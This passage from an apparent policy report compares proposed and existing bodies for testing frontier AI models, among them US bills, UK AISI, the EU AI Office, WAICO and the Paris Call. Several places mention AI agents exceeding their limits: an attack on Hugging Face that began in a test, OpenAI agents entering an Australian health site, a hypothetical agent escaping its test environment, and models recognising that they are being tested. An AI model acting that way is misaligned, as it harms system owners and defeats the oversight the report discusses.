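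Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the outcome uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

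The bills would create quite different national bodies.

| Bill | Who would judge a model | Before release | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, then the Commerce Secretary | Nobody has to approve it | Emergency order to suspend or restrict it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
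| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Outside reviewers under federal oversight | Developer must have a safety framework | Civil penalties and emergency powers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Developer must be able to shut it down | Order to slow or stop it, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill dated 23 July, would set stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Sexton objects that the laboratories would pay their own auditors, and that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

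The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would come closest to a compulsory national test. It covers help that models could give with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But a developer could go ahead if the NSA missed its review deadline, so models would get through if the agency were understaffed. The NSA has the clearances and the skill, but it would be an awkward body for other countries to follow. When its computer security centre ran the Orange Book evaluations, European governments responded by writing their own criteria.

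The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name, under which NIST would lead the testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act's emergency powers might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

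Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any of these. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Wiblin wants much stronger rules but thinks getting them would probably take another shock on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, he suggests putting money for CAISI into a budget or defence bill that the president can't easily refuse. This seems the most likely way for the United States to get a better testing body soon, though developers could still decline to use it.

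Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed. Some states have already acted. Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that New York launched its own testing programme in November with more than 80 scientists, who for now can study only what companies make public. A government that wanted to follow the American standard might soon have to choose between several.

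### Britain, the European Union and Australia

UK AISI has the best public record of any government evaluator. It hired early from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, including some American models before their release. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. CEPA's author held a Google policy fellowship, and Google is one of the companies that give AISI access. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has also called AISI's work "world-leading".

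UK AISI can't order a company to do anything. It depends on developers' goodwill for its most valuable work, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop sending it models. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. But the institute has outlasted the Conservative government that created it, and it publishes its testing software for others to use.

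The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access that may include source code. The Commission can also order a dangerous model off the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

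These powers are only four months old, and a right to examine a model is of little use without people who can elicit its abilities. The AI Office has some experience from running hacking tests in the International Network's third exercise, but it has not yet built a public record like Britain's.

Australia had no plans on this scale until OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November, the government released the 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the plan. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, let independent evaluators examine their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian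 AI Safety Institute would give it technical advice. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which models count.

### Which body others could follow

No existing body does well on all five of the qualities that a foreign government would probably look for.

| | Expertise | Access to models | Independence from companies | Legal force | Political durability |
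|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, but stretched | By agreement | Public body | None of its own | Weak without a law |
| SAFA (planned) | Potentially strong | Probably good for founders' models | Weak | None | Depends on three rivals |
| UK AISI | Strong | By agreement | Public body, but needs goodwill | None | Fairly good |
| EU AI Office | Still developing | Legal right | Public body | Strong within the EU | Good, since it rests on a law |
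| Australian regulator (planned) | Would rely on its safety institute | Planned legal right | Planned public body | Planned | Unknown |

A country that wanted to copy a testing method would do best to start with UK AISI, because it can inspect UK AISI's tools. CAISI may be as skilled in some fields, but its most important tests are likely to be classified. The European rules are a more useful model for a country's own law than anything the United States has passed, though a country with a small market could not expect developers to stay if it threatened the same fines.

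Accepting another body's results is a harder choice. SAFA could produce more results than CAISI, and sooner, but few governments would let three companies certify their own products. The results would be more convincing if a publicly funded CAISI checked SAFA's work, which would also provide some of the supervision that makes FINRA credible. This arrangement would still need a law to keep developers from leaving.

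Governments can also draw on more than one of these bodies, using British methods to apply their own legal powers. Australia could do this fairly easily, because its institute already works with Britain's and it hasn't written its law yet. That law will have to define a frontier model, and the definition is unlikely to be American unless the US government publishes its framework first.

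## What governments have agreed in 2025 and 2026

Other governments acted in 2026 without waiting for the United States to settle on a testing body. Some founded an AI organisation in Shanghai, some asked the UN to explore a new institution, and six signed a declaration in Paris on independent evaluation. The United States joined none of these efforts, and for a time it kept Britain, its oldest partner in testing, from examining new American models before release.

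### Summits in Paris and Évian

In February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that US Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" and that Britain had cited its national interest. In the text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories recognised the need for a "global reflection" on AI governance that would cover safety, sustainable development, innovation and international law. Recognising this need does not require a government to test AI models.

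That September, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They included senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With a month left, governments aren't close to agreeing on a general list of them.

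The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days before they arrived, the American export order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute added to European distrust of American dominance. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted the democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman told them that countries needed an international forum to draw up limits, according to WOKV (2026).

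The United States did take part at Évian, which may be why the result was modest. The access scheme would do little for testing. A partner country's banks could use a finished model to look for flaws in their own software, but an evaluator needs time with the model before release and access to a version with its mitigations turned off.

### China's organisation and the telecommunications standard

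On 16 July, two days after Hassabis published his essay, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. The only full list of founders available for this report is in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, which is not a usual source for diplomatic news. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but no member of the G7 or the EU. The African governments make up about a third of the founders and would have no say in the body Hassabis proposes.

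President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. WAICO rests on a treaty, so joining it is a legal commitment, unlike signing a declaration. But the aims Xinhua reports from the founding agreement are only that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, with no duty to test a model or to keep a dangerous one off the market. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so any such duty would fall mostly on Chinese developers, and Beijing presumably won't let the other 28 members impose one.

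China has gone further on testing methods in an older organisation, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it called the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an effort led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology to turn that standard into a testing system. Its backers call the system global public infrastructure for AI evaluation.

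Hassabis hoped an American body would take much the same route, but here the national organisation is Chinese. This route also has an advantage under the trade rules, because almost every government can take part in the ITU. But benchmarks don't set a threshold, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Arnaud Taddei of the chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it".

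### The United Nations and the Call for Control

The UN has mostly provided places to talk. In July its 40-member scientific panel warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance then met in Geneva. The second will take place in May 2027, and an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December is supposed to build support for it.

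Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy secretary-general of the ITU, a UN agency, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present climate. He said that left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. His view partly supports Hassabis's order of events, but only because the alternatives look worse.

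On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders support it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not among them.

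The leaders want developers to test every advanced model before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined threshold. The call is not binding, and it doesn't propose a threshold or specify any consequence for crossing one beyond a meeting of governments.

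Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that he would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable test methods and cross-border incident reporting, because countries don't trust one another enough for more. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Negotiators would still have to settle whether one country must recognise another's evaluation, and whether an international body could enforce anything.

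Balakrishnan's starting point fits what evaluators have already achieved. But it postpones the subjects on which governments are most tempted to cheat, and Fearon's argument about enforcement is a reason against postponing them.

### Washington and Beijing

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi first agreed to a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

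In Washington in September, the United States and China added a channel for warning each other of incidents. They also agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to meet again by or in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match, though the White House's, on 25 September, refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue". Neither announcement lists the dangers or specifies a threshold or a test.

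The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will be of little use until each government knows when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other about them. He expects that they would report an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The United States may be moving towards the domestic rules Triolo describes, as Trump's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

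Rival governments can be honest with each other about accidents of this kind more easily than about test results. Suppose an American laboratory's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, and telling Beijing would cause Washington embarrassment equivalent to, say, a $1 billion loss. If Washington stays silent, there is a 5% chance that Beijing mistakes the break-in for an attack and retaliates, costing Washington $40 billion. Silence therefore costs $2 billion on average, so even a selfish government would send the warning. But if the agent escapes its test environment without leaving the laboratory's own network, Beijing sees nothing it could misread. Silence then costs nothing, and the two governments are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Most bad test results would be like this second case.

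On 10 November Bessent went further than the September announcements. He expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the first sign of the two governments working together on testing methods.

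Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This may be the closest governments came in 2026 to one of the red lines that the 200 signatories had asked for. It extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it could check the other's weapons, and Bessent didn't mention any exchange of testing practices in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

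The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump* appeared soon afterwards. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

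Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Shenzhen gives little reason to disagree, though the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. (The G20 brings together the largest economies.)

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and the British institute examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. OpenAI signed an agreement with the American institute that August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, expressed the same hope then that Hassabis did later, for "a framework that the rest of the world can build on" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

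In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg reported that the company did not tell UK AISI why it was holding back its latest Mythos model.

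The *Telegraph* first reported on 11 October that Washington had changed its mind. Reuters' summary of that story, published in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, calls the original measure a request, while LBC calls it a ban. The difference hardly mattered because the developers had no duty to give Britain anything, so a request was enough to stop them.

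Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal and confirmed it the next day. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had got ministers and technology executives talking. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models.

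Cooperation survived only because the American government decided to restore what it had taken away. Britain has the best-funded government evaluator, a close alliance with Washington and a minister willing to argue its case. A country with none of these would probably have waited longer. Any government that planned to rely on British results would also have depended on American permission.

The episode also shows a practical flaw in testing nationally first. Both Hassabis and the June order allow American evaluators up to 30 days before a model goes to others. If the American evaluators kept a model to themselves for all 30 days and its developer then released it immediately, British evaluators would get it on the same day as customers. Other countries could take part in the release decision only if their evaluators worked alongside the Americans or the developer agreed to wait for them.

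### The scientists' letter and the opponents of a new body

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the containment of models that are good at hacking. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set containment standards for the whole industry, keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. The scientists want developers to keep frontier models physically separate from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They don't think voluntary commitments such as the White House accord are enough.

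Their request is narrower than the Call for Control and might be easier to satisfy. Governments would only have to agree on how a laboratory must contain a model while testing its hacking ability, not on how much of that ability to allow. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet far more easily than whether a colleague abroad tried hard enough to elicit an ability. However, isolation may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

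Trump is the most important opponent. He has rejected technology executives' calls for a coordinated global approach and has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". He is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. A rule would reduce the American lead somewhat if it slowed only American companies, but not necessarily if it slowed Chinese companies equally. The United States would, however, have to be able to tell whether China was following the rule.

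The EU, by contrast, objects that its AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, as the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters four days before the scientists published their letter. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the Call for Control less than three weeks before Virkkunen's remark. The two positions are compatible if a UN institution is meant for countries outside the EU. But the act, like any rule based on sales, wouldn't cover a model that a foreign laboratory never offers in Europe.

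Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia considers some proposals too broad. In a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, he argues against a general licensing regime and for extra duties only where a model has serious hacking ability and would foreseeably expose others to it. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and restrict access to the most dangerous functions. This would spare small companies and security researchers a lot of paperwork, but regulators would need an agreed definition of "serious", which raises the threshold problem again.

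### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some in person and others by video. Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but their governments did not sign the resulting text. The six governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, but Google and Meta did not.

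Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the most specific of the year's declarations. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives a full summary of what its signatories promised:

- to build a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, using the International Network's work
- to pay particular attention to hacking, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and to loss of control
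- to publish results that aren't sensitive, in standard formats, in one public repository
- to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

Developers also committed to letting qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to building in ways to shut the models down. Governments committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

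The repository could help outsiders tell whether two results are comparable if its standard format includes the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rule. A format that includes only the score will make results look comparable when they aren't. The promise leaves out sensitive results, which are often the ones that matter most.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Élysée's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models.

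| | WAICO | Call for Control | Paris Call | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No | Yes |
| France | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | No | No |

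No column has both the United States and China. Only two of the International Network's ten members, Canada and France, signed the declaration that proposes to build on the Network's work. Britain, which coordinates the Network this year, did not sign. Kenya's position is more encouraging, because it belongs to both WAICO and the Network and could carry test methods from one to the other if it had the evaluators.

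### Principles, methods and consequences

The texts cover the six points to be agreed very unevenly.

| | WAICO | Call for Control | US-China dialogue | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | General safety | Frontier risks in general | Incidents and military use | Hacking, weapons, loss of control |
| Threshold | None announced | To be defined | None announced | None |
| Method | None announced | Common standards, to be written | Exchange of practices expected | Common framework, to be written |
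| Timing and access | None announced | Before release, with enough access | None announced | Independent experts, no fixed date |
| Who sees results | None announced | Governments share incident reports | Each government, for incidents | Public, except sensitive results |
| After a failure | None announced | Governments meet | A warning to the other side | Developers able to shut models down |
| Binding? | Treaty, but no known testing duty | No | Political promise | No |

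Governments have converged most on principles. Leaders who agree on little else now say that humans must stay in control of AI, and most of the texts call for reporting serious incidents across borders. Governments can agree to these principles without giving up much, as the United States did when it agreed with China on human control in the same week that it tightened the chip rules.

Governments have made real but narrow progress on testing methods, nearly all of it among countries that already trust one another. Besides the Network's guidance, Australia and Canada signed a memorandum to exchange evaluation methods and do joint research through their safety institutes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the memorandum before the Australian institute existed. The main danger is that two sets of methods will develop, as first happened in computer security,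 with one in the Network without China and the other in the ITU under Chinese leadership. The exchange that Bessent expected could help prevent this if it takes place.

Governments have agreed on almost nothing about what should happen when a model fails a test. No government has promised another that it will hold back a model that fails, and no text sets a failing score. One government took the firmest actions of 2026, the June export order and the block on British testing, without consulting anyone else's standard.

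Andy Burnham hopes to change this when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either could reduce the standards to principles again.
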